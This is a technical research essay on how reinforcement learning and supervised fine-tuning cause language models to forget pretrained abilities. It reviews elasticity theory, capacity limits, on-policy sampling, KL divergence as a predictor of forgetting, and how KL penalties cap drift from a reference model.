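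Ji and colleagues interpret each dataset as a spring whose stiffness is its size, so later fine-tuning stretches the small ones most. If pretraining took 10 trillion tokens and alignment 10 billion, the ratio k is 1,000, and a disturbance that shifts the model by 0.5 nats on the alignment data would shift it by only about 0.0005 on the pretraining data. This relationship is linear, like Hooke's law, and has no threshold at which the model abruptly loses its pretraining.

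The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities at the ends of the branches follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. Peking University's project page for the paper gives another version, in which the pretraining data includes parts distributed like the alignment data and the later data. That would be a strong assumption for RL that produces behaviour with no counterpart in pretraining text.

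There is also a problem with the signs. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the probability masses that the three datasets give to a random leaf of the tree, with a common mean μ. Differentiating the integrals in the proof at l = 0 gives, up to a shared positive factor,

$$g_j = \mu\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{X_j}{kX_1+X_2}\right] - \frac{\mu}{k+1}, \qquad k\,g_1 + g_2 = \mu - \mu = 0,$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the rates of change for the pretraining and alignment data. So g₂ = −k g₁. The change for the alignment data is indeed k times larger, but the two changes have opposite signs and can't both be positive. The approximations in the proof discard terms as large as the result for D₁, which is how the wrong sign arises. When k is large, the alignment data's rate is the one that rises. By the paper's definition a higher normalised rate means a shorter code, although its text reads a lower rate as better, so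 the model would compress the alignment data slightly better after the disturbance. The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments.

The weighted average in this theory does provide a scale for the ratio of later data to pretraining data. If later data amounts to r times the pretraining data, the pretraining data has a weight of 1/(1 + r), which falls to one half at r = 1. If none of the later responses ever occurs in pretraining, each pretraining response becomes 1 + r times less likely, which raises its loss by ln(1 + r) nats. That is 0.10 nats at r = 0.1, 0.69 at r = 1 and 2.4 at r = 10, which barely changes the loss per token over a response of 1,000 tokens. The loss rises smoothly, so a ratio of 1 marks only the point of equal weight. The calculation also requires the model to train on all the data together, which amounts to replaying the entire pretraining corpus during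 later training. Training in successive stages does not keep the pretraining data at this weight.

### Tests of elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning pretrained Llama models on three equal parts of a dataset, saving a checkpoint after each part. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. The second direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins of 0.0002 to 0.096. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, because the loss on a text includes the text's entropy.

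Their test of rebound, the return towards the pretrained distribution, is more informative. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training started with better scores but dropped faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models being close to the pretrained distribution.

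Ji and colleagues also found a stronger rebound in models with more pretraining. They compared TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on between 0.1 and 3 trillion tokens, and those with more pretraining lost the fine-tuned behaviour faster at first, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the researchers measured sentiment and safety scores, not compression rates, so the experiments don't test whether the effect is proportional to dataset size. The experiments also don't show that the rest of the pretrained prior stayed intact.

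Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound experiments with newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and found that the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour. This also happened in the other direction, when models they had fine-tuned on misaligned answers behaved normally again after a few steps on benign ones.

Their explanation doesn't involve dataset sizes. In the simplest version of their theory, the model chooses a single token and training on one token has no side effects on others. The pull against an aligned state is then

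$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (q_i^{+})^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_j (q_j^{-})^2,$$

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the model's current probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and q⁺ and q⁻ are its distributions within each group. A sum of squares is largest when a distribution concentrates on a few answers, so narrow alignment training should come undone more easily. Huang and colleagues tested this by teaching models to refuse harmful requests, either with one fixed sentence or with more varied answers. From the same level of safety, the models with narrower training lost their refusals faster, even when the later data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

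They also found that the return is incomplete. They checked how probable the earlier fine-tuning data still was to Gemma 2 2B models whose measured behaviour had returned to its starting level. On safe answers, in one of three repetitions, the average log probability per token was −1.376 in the model without that fine-tuning, −1.152 after 128 steps of it and −1.041 after 1,024 steps. Models with more earlier fine-tuning also relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining would not leave traces that depend on the length of earlier fine-tuning, so elasticity can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with their theory, since they can't measure its forces directly in a large model.

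*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on elasticity and argues that the return is strongest when the new examples differ greatly from what the aligned model would predict.

The elasticity theorem doesn't cover long RL, because it requires the later data to be much smaller than the alignment data. The hypothetical RL run has 1 million trajectories, about as many as the examples in Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, and a run at compute parity has 750 times more. Ji and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. Neither group tested a model learning from rewards on text it had just written. If elasticity did carry over to RL, long RL would probably wear away the behaviour that supervised fine-tuning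 added well before it damaged the pretrained prior.

### Limited capacity

Limited storage could produce a real kink at the point where a model fills up and has to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

To separate this effect from ordinary drift, they added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss on forward KL from the base model, measured on replay text. The KL penalty in RL uses reverse KL instead. If a large weight on the added penalty prevents forgetting and still allows learning, capacity is not the obstacle. If some forgetting can't be prevented this way without also blocking learning, that is evidence that the model has run out of capacity.

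Marek and colleagues sampled replay text from a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, and it worked as well as real pretraining text. In a model with 205 million parameters pretrained on 30 billion tokens, about 150 per parameter, a weight of 10 on the KL term nearly eliminated forgetting while the model trained on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The term also almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of general knowledge when Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a finished assistant with a billion parameters, learned a hardware description language from about 200,000 examples.

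The capacity experiments used smaller models and web text in English and Spanish. In one set, models with 6 million parameters had different amounts of pretraining. In another, models of different sizes trained until they reached the same pretraining loss. Each model then trained on new data until it reached a fixed loss. Marek and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it needed more than 100 passes through that data. With a weak KL term, every model reached the target but forgot a lot. With a strong one, the small models and those with very long pretraining forgot less but failed to reach the target.

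The lower bound on forgetting is clearest in two English–Spanish models with 6 million parameters each, pretrained on about 120 million tokens (20 per parameter) and 100 billion tokens (17,000 per parameter). Changing the weight on the KL term only moved the heavily pretrained model along a trade-off between Spanish and English.

Marek and colleagues don't say how many tokens per parameter fill a model, and counting bits doesn't give a number either. At roughly 3 bits per token, even 20 tokens per parameter would carry 60 bits, many times the estimated capacity, yet the model with that much pretraining still had room, so models evidently store only a small part of their training data. Marek and colleagues also infer capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring it, and most of their models had no more than 46 million parameters.

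Springer and colleagues found a related effect in larger models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different stages of its pretraining. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions got worse beyond a turning point of about 2.5 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and also did worse on reasoning and question answering. OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model showed no turning point up to 3 trillion tokens, but by then it had been trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 for the smaller model at its turning point.

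OLMo's learning rate fell during pretraining, which could have affected these comparisons. To rule this out, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, always ending at a learning rate of zero. They then added random noise to the weights or fine-tuned the models. Disturbances of the same size increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on pretraining text more after longer pretraining. Larger disturbances also moved the turning point to a smaller pretraining budget.

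These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold ratio. When two models of the same size received the same later training, the one with more pretraining forgot more, even though its budget ratio was smaller. If forgetting depended only on the ratio and rose with it, that model would have forgotten less. Elasticity also predicts that longer pretraining makes the prior more resistant to change, but Ji and colleagues inferred this from how quickly fine-tuned behaviour disappeared. Springer and colleagues measured the loss on pretraining text itself, which is closer to the question. Both observations can hold if long pretraining makes a model quick to lose fine-tuned behaviour and also more prone to forget what it learned before fine-tuning.

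Capacity is also measured in bits per parameter, so whether it limits RL would depend on how much new information a run adds. The run at compute parity supplies at most 750 million bits of reward. Its prompts, about 47 billion tokens, add some 140 billion bits if the model stores all of their information. That would take up at most 7% of the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bits per parameter. It would be about 70 times the capacity of a model with a billion parameters, though the model would not need to store most of it. The estimate isn't a strict limit, because it leaves out any text that the model randomly samples and then memorises. Running out of capacity therefore seems a more serious concern for small models with very long pretraining than for the largest ones.

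Marek and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues left RL to future work. A direct test would put several checkpoints from one pretraining run through the same RL run and compare their forgetting. If elasticity holds for RL, the later checkpoints should forget less of their pretraining, and if capacity or growing fragility matters more, they should forget more.

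## How on-policy data changes forgetting

Every curve fitted so far describes a model learning from text it did not write. Several research groups have found that models forget much less when they learn from their own text, as they do in RL, and one group has a theorem that may explain why.

### Reweighting what the model already writes

Suppose a base model gives one right answer to a prompt 0.75% of the time, another right answer 0.25% of the time, and wrong answers the other 99% of the time. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can supply a right answer from elsewhere, however unlikely the base model is to give it. If that answer has 200 tokens and the base model's average loss on it is 0.5 nats per token, the base model gives it with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. A model trained until it always gives this answer has a reverse KL of 100 nats from the base model.

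With on-policy data, that answer would almost never appear in a batch, so updates could almost never raise its probability directly. The simplest on-policy method samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. In the example, the remaining answers keep the base model's three-to-one split.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this filtering picks out the nearest possible solution. Their lemma covers a finite set of outputs and a reward R that is either 0 or 1. Let π₀ be the base model's distribution, S the set of outputs with reward 1, and p the probability that π₀ gives to S, which is the base model's success rate. For any distribution q that always succeeds,

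$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q keeps the base model's proportions among the right answers. The nearest solution is therefore ln(1/p) nats of reverse KL from the base model. That is 0.7 nats if the base model succeeds half the time, 4.6 nats at a success rate of 1%, and 13.8 nats at a success rate of one in a million.

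The distance to the nearest perfect policy doesn't depend on the number of training steps or tokens. It also covers a whole completion, so 4.6 nats over 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0005 nats per token. Each new training prompt adds its own distance, which is larger for harder prompts. But the model learns little directly from prompts it almost never solves. With 64 attempts per prompt, a model with a 1% success rate gets at least one success on 47% of prompts, while a model with a one-in-a-million rate gets one on 0.006%.

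### What the theorem assumes

The lemma describes an ideal target. Shenfeld and colleagues go on to claim that policy gradient training reaches it. Their theorem takes a finite output set, a binary reward and a convex family Π of policies that the model can represent. Under suitable regularity conditions, training converges to

$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

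where P* is the set of policies that always succeed. The proof treats each round of RL as two projections. Filtering finds the perfect distribution nearest to the current model, and the gradient update then moves the model towards that distribution.

More specifically, the appendix requires the policies to form an exponential family (a class of distributions with a particular algebraic form) in which every output has some probability, and the family must contain a policy that always succeeds. Each update must also complete its projection, or the errors must add up to a finite total over the run. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network does not generally meet the first condition. Taken literally, the conditions also conflict, because a policy that gives every output some probability can't always succeed unless every output is a success. The nearest solution can therefore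 only be a limit that training approaches.

The requirement to complete each projection matters most, because ordinary policy gradient training takes only a small step before sampling again. If a separate score controls the probability of each answer, a right answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the more common right answer pulls ahead. In the example, the ratio between the two right answers starts at 3 to 1, reaches about 20 to 1 when the model succeeds half the time, and reaches about 190 to 1 at 99% success. The nearest solution keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. Reverse KL increases only slightly with this narrowing. It is 4.76 nats, compared with 4.50 for the nearest policy with the same success rate.

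The numbers would differ in a real network, which shares its parameters between answers, but there is some sign of the same effect. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, measured the variety of a model's final answers to competition mathematics problems. The entropy was 2.45 for the starting model, 1.35 after GRPO and 0.85 after supervised fine-tuning. Part of the fall reflects fewer wrong answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that RL amplifies every valid strategy the model starts with, while supervised fine-tuning reinforces only those in the demonstrations. The example is compatible with this, since the rarer right answer still ends at 0.5%, twice its starting probability. On-policy training can thus favour the answers a model already tends to give while reducing their variety.

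### Forgetting in matched experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with supervised training on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model. The new task was mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. The RL runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. The supervised runs learned from correct answers by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from answers by GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming.

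As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the other tests hardly changed. When the supervised models improved, their scores on the other tests fell substantially. The effect was strongest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop elsewhere. The pattern also held for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a simulated robot arm. It learned to pick up a can and was then tested on whether it could still open and close drawers.

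Comparing whole sets of models was sensible, because one badly chosen learning rate could make either method look destructive. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each method the same two passes through the training prompts, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU test) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. REINFORCE is the classic policy gradient method, without GRPO's comparison between answers. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

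| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
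| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The other tasks included two safety tests, so the drop covers some safety behavior as well as knowledge. Chen and colleagues also tested general conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. It won none after supervised training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 42.0% after RL on the same puzzle.

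Supervised fine-tuning does not always cause forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. A gentle supervised run raised its score from 44.8% to 51.2% with essentially no forgetting, while a small RL run reached only 47.2%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a supervised Qwen model beat the RL models on a set of graduate-level science questions outside its training. Its demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model and suited it much better than they suited a Gemma model, which forgot more widely.

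### Which feature of RL protects earlier abilities

RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways. It trains on the model's own samples, and it can make wrong answers less likely as well as right answers more likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry task.

| Method | Source of the text | Pushes down wrong answers? |
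|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The current model | No |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Other models | No |

Models trained with 1–0 REINFORCE, which learns only from the model's own correct answers, behaved like those trained with GRPO. Models trained with SimPO, which teaches the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, behaved like those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Models trained on their own samples reached the same performance with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. The test used a single task, but the REINFORCE results in *Retaining by Doing* agree with it. Chen and colleagues also found that GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with and without a KL penalty, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

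One of their results fits the lemma badly. They had the base model answer each prompt five times, then ran supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. According to the lemma, this filtering gives the nearest solution, yet the models forgot severely. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after training on general knowledge this way, more than the 28.9 it lost when it learned from a larger model's answers. Khan and colleagues found the same weakness in Qwen 2.5 3B, which fell from 80.5% to 51.8% on a set of science questions after learning from its own filtered answers but scored 80.2% after GRPO.

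A likely reason is that five answers represent the model's distribution poorly. If a typical 200-token answer has an average negative log-probability of 0.3 nats per token, its total probability is e⁻⁶⁰. Supervised training on one such answer until the model always repeats it moves the model 60 nats from its original distribution, even though the model wrote the answer itself. RL is much less likely to fix on particular wordings, because it keeps drawing fresh samples and a GRPO update vanishes when every answer in a group earns the same reward.

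Refreshing the samples helps supervised training too. When Chen and colleagues regenerated the answers at the start of each pass, the models matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task and forgot little or nothing. The TMS method of Khan and colleagues, which needs no reward, mixes answers from ten checkpoints of an earlier training run and left the Qwen model at 79.2% on the science questions. The source of the text therefore matters more than whether the algorithm counts as RL, and the text has to change as the model does.

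### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

If forgetting depends on how far the outputs move, KL should predict it whatever the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on an image network small enough to train to completion hundreds of times. The network first learned to label clothing and to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, from 500 images of each kind. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally accurate. They then trained the network only on digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

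Forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 under a quadratic fit. The same curve held for RL and for supervised training on two different arbitrary labellings. Reverse KL reached 0.93, and total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, reached 0.80. The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure. If the relationship with KL holds more widely, developers can estimate forgetting from KL on the new task instead of testing every old ability.

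Because the network was small, the researchers could calculate the correct labelling nearest to the pretrained network for each image. Supervised training on these labellings caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL protects against forgetting only by leading to nearby solutions.

In the language models the quadratic fit had an R² of only 0.71, and other evidence is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. A straight line with that correlation explains about 27% of the variance. Their individual cases show large exceptions:

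| Model, task and method | Forward KL | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge, supervised on own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, knowledge, supervised on another model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown, GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown, GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The model with the smallest KL forgot the most. This may be partly because KL adds up over a completion, so long puzzle solutions produce larger values than short answers to knowledge questions. Within each task, GRPO had a far smaller KL than supervised training. On Countdown, KL was 35 and 71 for GRPO, compared with 847 and 1,255 for supervised training. KL therefore separated GRPO from supervised training well but ranked the supervised runs poorly by forgetting.

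Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured KL per token, which removes the effect of answer length. They trained Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to be safe, fine-tuned them on school mathematics at various learning rates, and measured rewards for safety and helpfulness. Both rewards fell as KL grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token in every model. This is a kind of threshold, measured in distance. Over a 200-token answer it amounts to 60 nats, 13 times the KL to the nearest solution of a task that the base model solves 1% of the time. Larger models lost less at a given KL, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off at all three sizes of supervised Qwen model they tested (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters).

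There is also a mathematical guarantee, though it concerns KL on the old tasks. Khan and colleagues prove that, for a score between 0 and 1,

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)}\right],$$

where x ranges over the test prompts, π_θ is the trained model, and the KL covers the whole answer. At 0.01 nats the score can change by at most 0.14. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 1, which every score satisfies anyway. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a similar bound. Because KL adds up over the tokens, the bound of Khan and colleagues is empty for a 10,000-token trajectory once the average passes 0.00005 nats per token. A small KL on old prompts guarantees little forgetting, but a large one guarantees nothing either way, and KL on the new task provides no such guarantee at all.

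### Forward and reverse KL near perfect success

The theorem is about reverse KL, but the best predictor in the image experiments was forward KL. The difference between the two grows as a model approaches perfect success. Suppose a base model succeeds 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate but preserves the proportions among right answers and among wrong ones. Of all policies with the same success rate, the trained policy is the closest to the base model in both directions of KL.

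| Success rate after training | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 99% | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.78 | 4.59 |
| 99.99% | 9.06 | 4.60 |

Reverse KL settles at ln(1/p), or 4.6 nats, while forward KL grows without limit, by 2.3 nats each time the failure rate falls tenfold. The ln(1/p) argument therefore gives a ceiling only for reverse KL, which was the slightly worse predictor. In the two-outcome case, plain policy gradient training with a fixed learning rate reduces the failure rate roughly as one over the number of steps, so forward KL rises with the logarithm of the number of steps. This is a forgetting curve of sorts, with no training budget at which its behaviour changes.

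Forward KL grows here only because the model has stopped giving wrong answers, which made up 99% of the base model's output. A model could have a very large forward KL on its training task without having lost anything useful. The predictor can therefore be accurate over the range of the experiments and fail on a long run that drives errors close to zero.

KL from the base model has one part that comes from the change in success rate and another that comes from changes in the relative probabilities among right answers and among wrong ones. Two models with the same success rate on every prompt have the same first part, whatever text they were trained on. At equal success rates, on-policy sampling can therefore reduce only the second part, by avoiding changes in relative probabilities that training on outside text can cause.

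By this measure, RL ends up nearer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning does, but in practice it does not reach the nearest solution. The nearest policy with a 90% success rate has a forward KL of at most 2.3 nats, however rarely the base model succeeded. Chen and colleagues measured 34.9 nats for the Qwen model trained with GRPO on Countdown. If a higher success rate were the only change, the model would have to fail just once in about 10¹⁵ attempts to reach 34.9 nats, so most of the movement must be in how it writes its answers.

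### Old and new behaviour as separate modes

Chen and colleagues use a toy model of two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for the new task, to explain why RL forgets less than supervised training. This result is unexpected because supervised training minimises forward KL from the target data to the model, which should push the model to cover everything in its target. RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, which tends to concentrate on one region, or mode, of the target and ignore the others.

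When the model is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old region to reach the new one, and RL forgets more than supervised training. By the time the overlap with the new target had risen by 0.9, the overlap with the old behaviour had fallen by 0.70 under reverse KL (RL) and 0.64 under forward KL (supervised training). RL forgets less if the model already has two bell curves and the smaller one lies between the old behaviour and the new target. Supervised training stretches the smaller curve and takes probability from the larger one, which loses 0.12 of its overlap with the old behaviour. RL moves the smaller curve to the new target and leaves the larger one mostly intact.

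A pretrained language model plausibly resembles the second case, since its prior contains many kinds of writer. Rewards for good code could then change how the model behaves as a programmer without changing its other personas. In the simulation, however, RL also began to forget when the researchers increased the new target's distance from the model's smaller curve from 3 units to 4–6. RL that only sharpens existing skills may therefore be much safer for the prior than RL that demands behaviour unlike anything in pretraining.

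The comparison also favours RL from the start. With a KL penalty, the best attainable policy is the base model's distribution with extra weight on rewarded outputs, so old behaviour remains part of the target, whereas the supervised data contains only the new task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for separated modes, in which reverse-KL updates disturb the old mode only through an exponentially small overlap, and its RL target explicitly includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives. RL without a penalty has no old behaviour in its target, so the mode argument does not fully explain why those runs also forget little.

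### Changes inside the network

A model's outputs can change while its internal representations stay the same, or the reverse. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changed their models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the base and trained models place the same texts close together. The RL model scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56, although the two had similar accuracy on the new task.

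In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions. A circuit is a set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The base model's circuit had 297 heads, about 52% of all its heads. Supervised fine-tuning preserved 52% of the circuit's heads, and RL preserved 68%. The RL model retained its old abilities better than the supervised model despite having a larger KL from the base model on the old tasks, which is an exception to the rule that KL predicts forgetting.

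RL started from the supervised model, so the experiment shows RL restoring heads that supervised training had displaced, but not what RL would have done to the base model directly. Chance overlap is also high. The supervised model's circuit contains 265 of the 576 heads, so a random set of that size would include 46% of the base circuit on average. For the RL model's 296 heads, the figure is 51%. The supervised result is close to chance, and repeating the search on the unchanged base model would show how much of the gap is noise. The study covers one model and only its attention heads.

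Nie reports another case in which models about equally far from the base model forgot different amounts. The small Qwen model kept 83% of its scores on two general tests after an aggressive supervised run and 99% after RL. It kept 95% after a third run, in which it wrote its own partial answers and the damaged model from the supervised run continued them. All three models were 0.0109 to 0.0110 from the base model on Nie's scale. That scale compares word-level features of the text, so the result does not refute a law about KL. The evidence comes from one small model and a few short tests, so it is mainly a reason not to summarise drift in a single number.

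### Why a curve from outside text need not transfer

All of these experiments were short. The general-knowledge runs in *Retaining by Doing* made two passes through 12,000 prompts at a batch size of 128, which is about 190 steps. Arguments that assume small updates are weaker over longer runs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds the rise in old-task loss by a constant times the KL of a single, sufficiently small update. Such a bound can be safe only near a minimum of the old-task loss. Elsewhere, a small step changes the loss in proportion to its length but changes the KL only in proportion to the length squared.

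A small bound on forgetting per step does not guarantee little forgetting over a long run. Suppose that each update moves the model by 10⁻⁷ nats on old prompts. The bound of Khan and colleagues then allows a change in score of 0.00045 per step, which adds up to 0.44 over the 977 steps of the hypothetical run from the earlier sections. After about 2,200 steps the total passes 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out, and a run at compute parity has 730,000 steps. Actual forgetting might be far smaller.

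On-policy data breaks the second step of the extrapolation, which places an RL budget on the horizontal axis of a supervised forgetting curve. After two passes through the same prompts, Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points under supervised training and none under GRPO. No fixed conversion between RL and supervised steps reconciles these results, because every point on a rising supervised curve corresponds to some forgetting. Khan and colleagues report such a curve for a Qwen model, whose score on science questions fell from 66.9% to 59.1% after 500 supervised steps on mathematics and to 45.2% after 5,000. The version they trained with GRPO scored 66.7%.

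The LoRA and Apple formulas have constants for the amount of text, and the Apple formula also accounts for its domain, but neither has a constant for the probability the model assigns to the text. This matters little when all the text comes from outside the model. In RL, the model generates the text, so a forgetting curve would also need a term for how far the training tasks are from what the model already does.

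## How KL penalties limit drift from the base model

On-policy sampling tends to keep a model near its base model even when the training objective has no term for closeness. Developers can add such a term, called a KL penalty, which changes the shape of the forgetting curve. A fixed penalty and a fixed reference model limit how far RL can move the model, however long training lasts. But the penalty applies only to training prompts, and the limit rises if developers replace the reference model during training.

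### The penalised objective and its best solution

Let π be the model in training and π_ref the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood when RL began. The penalised objective is

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A KL penalty with coefficient λ subtracts λ units of reward for each nat of reverse KL, so moving further from the reference model improves the objective only while each additional nat raises the reward by more than λ.

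For a given prompt, the best distribution is the reference reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(y)/\lambda}\right].$$

To see why, take the logarithm of π\* and put it into the definition of KL(π || π\*). The terms rearrange to

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \lambda \ln Z - J_\lambda(\pi).$$

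The term λ ln Z is the same for every π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest only when π = π\*. RL with a KL penalty therefore minimises the reverse KL from a fixed target, π\*. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes this from the penalty itself, which is the reverse KL from the reference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole trajectory of an agent that acts over many steps.

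Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the solution π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and e^(R/λ) as the likelihood, so λ sets how much the evidence counts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes the update modest, while an extremely weak one amounts to taking the evidence as absolute truth.

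The posterior keeps the prior's proportions among outputs that earn the same reward. In the earlier example, the base model gave one right answer three times as often as another, and plain policy gradient training widened that ratio to about 190 to 1. At the penalised optimum, both answers' probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio is still 3 to 1. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports the same contrast for strategies. Without a penalty, its theoretical model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a tiny penalty and unlimited training, it keeps the base model's proportions among the strategies that training favours.

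### A ceiling that does not depend on the budget

The formula for π\* also gives its distance from the reference. Reverse KL is E\*[R]/λ − ln Z and forward KL is ln Z − E_ref[R]/λ, where E\* and E_ref are averages over the outputs of π\* and π_ref. Adding them removes Z:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{*}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]}{\lambda}.$$

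Neither divergence can be negative, so each is at most the reward gained divided by λ. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, neither can exceed 1/λ nats per completion. The bound doesn't depend on the number of steps, tokens or FLOP.

Reverse KL has a similar limit during training. The reference model has zero KL from itself, so its J is its average reward. Any model with a higher J must therefore have a reverse KL below its gain in average reward over the reference model, divided by λ. If training starts from the reference model and every update improves J, the model stays below this limit, even if the network can't represent π\* exactly. Real updates are noisy and sometimes lower J, but a model above the limit would have a lower J than it had before training.

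For a pass/fail reward, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gives the success rate that training approaches:

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\lambda}}.$$

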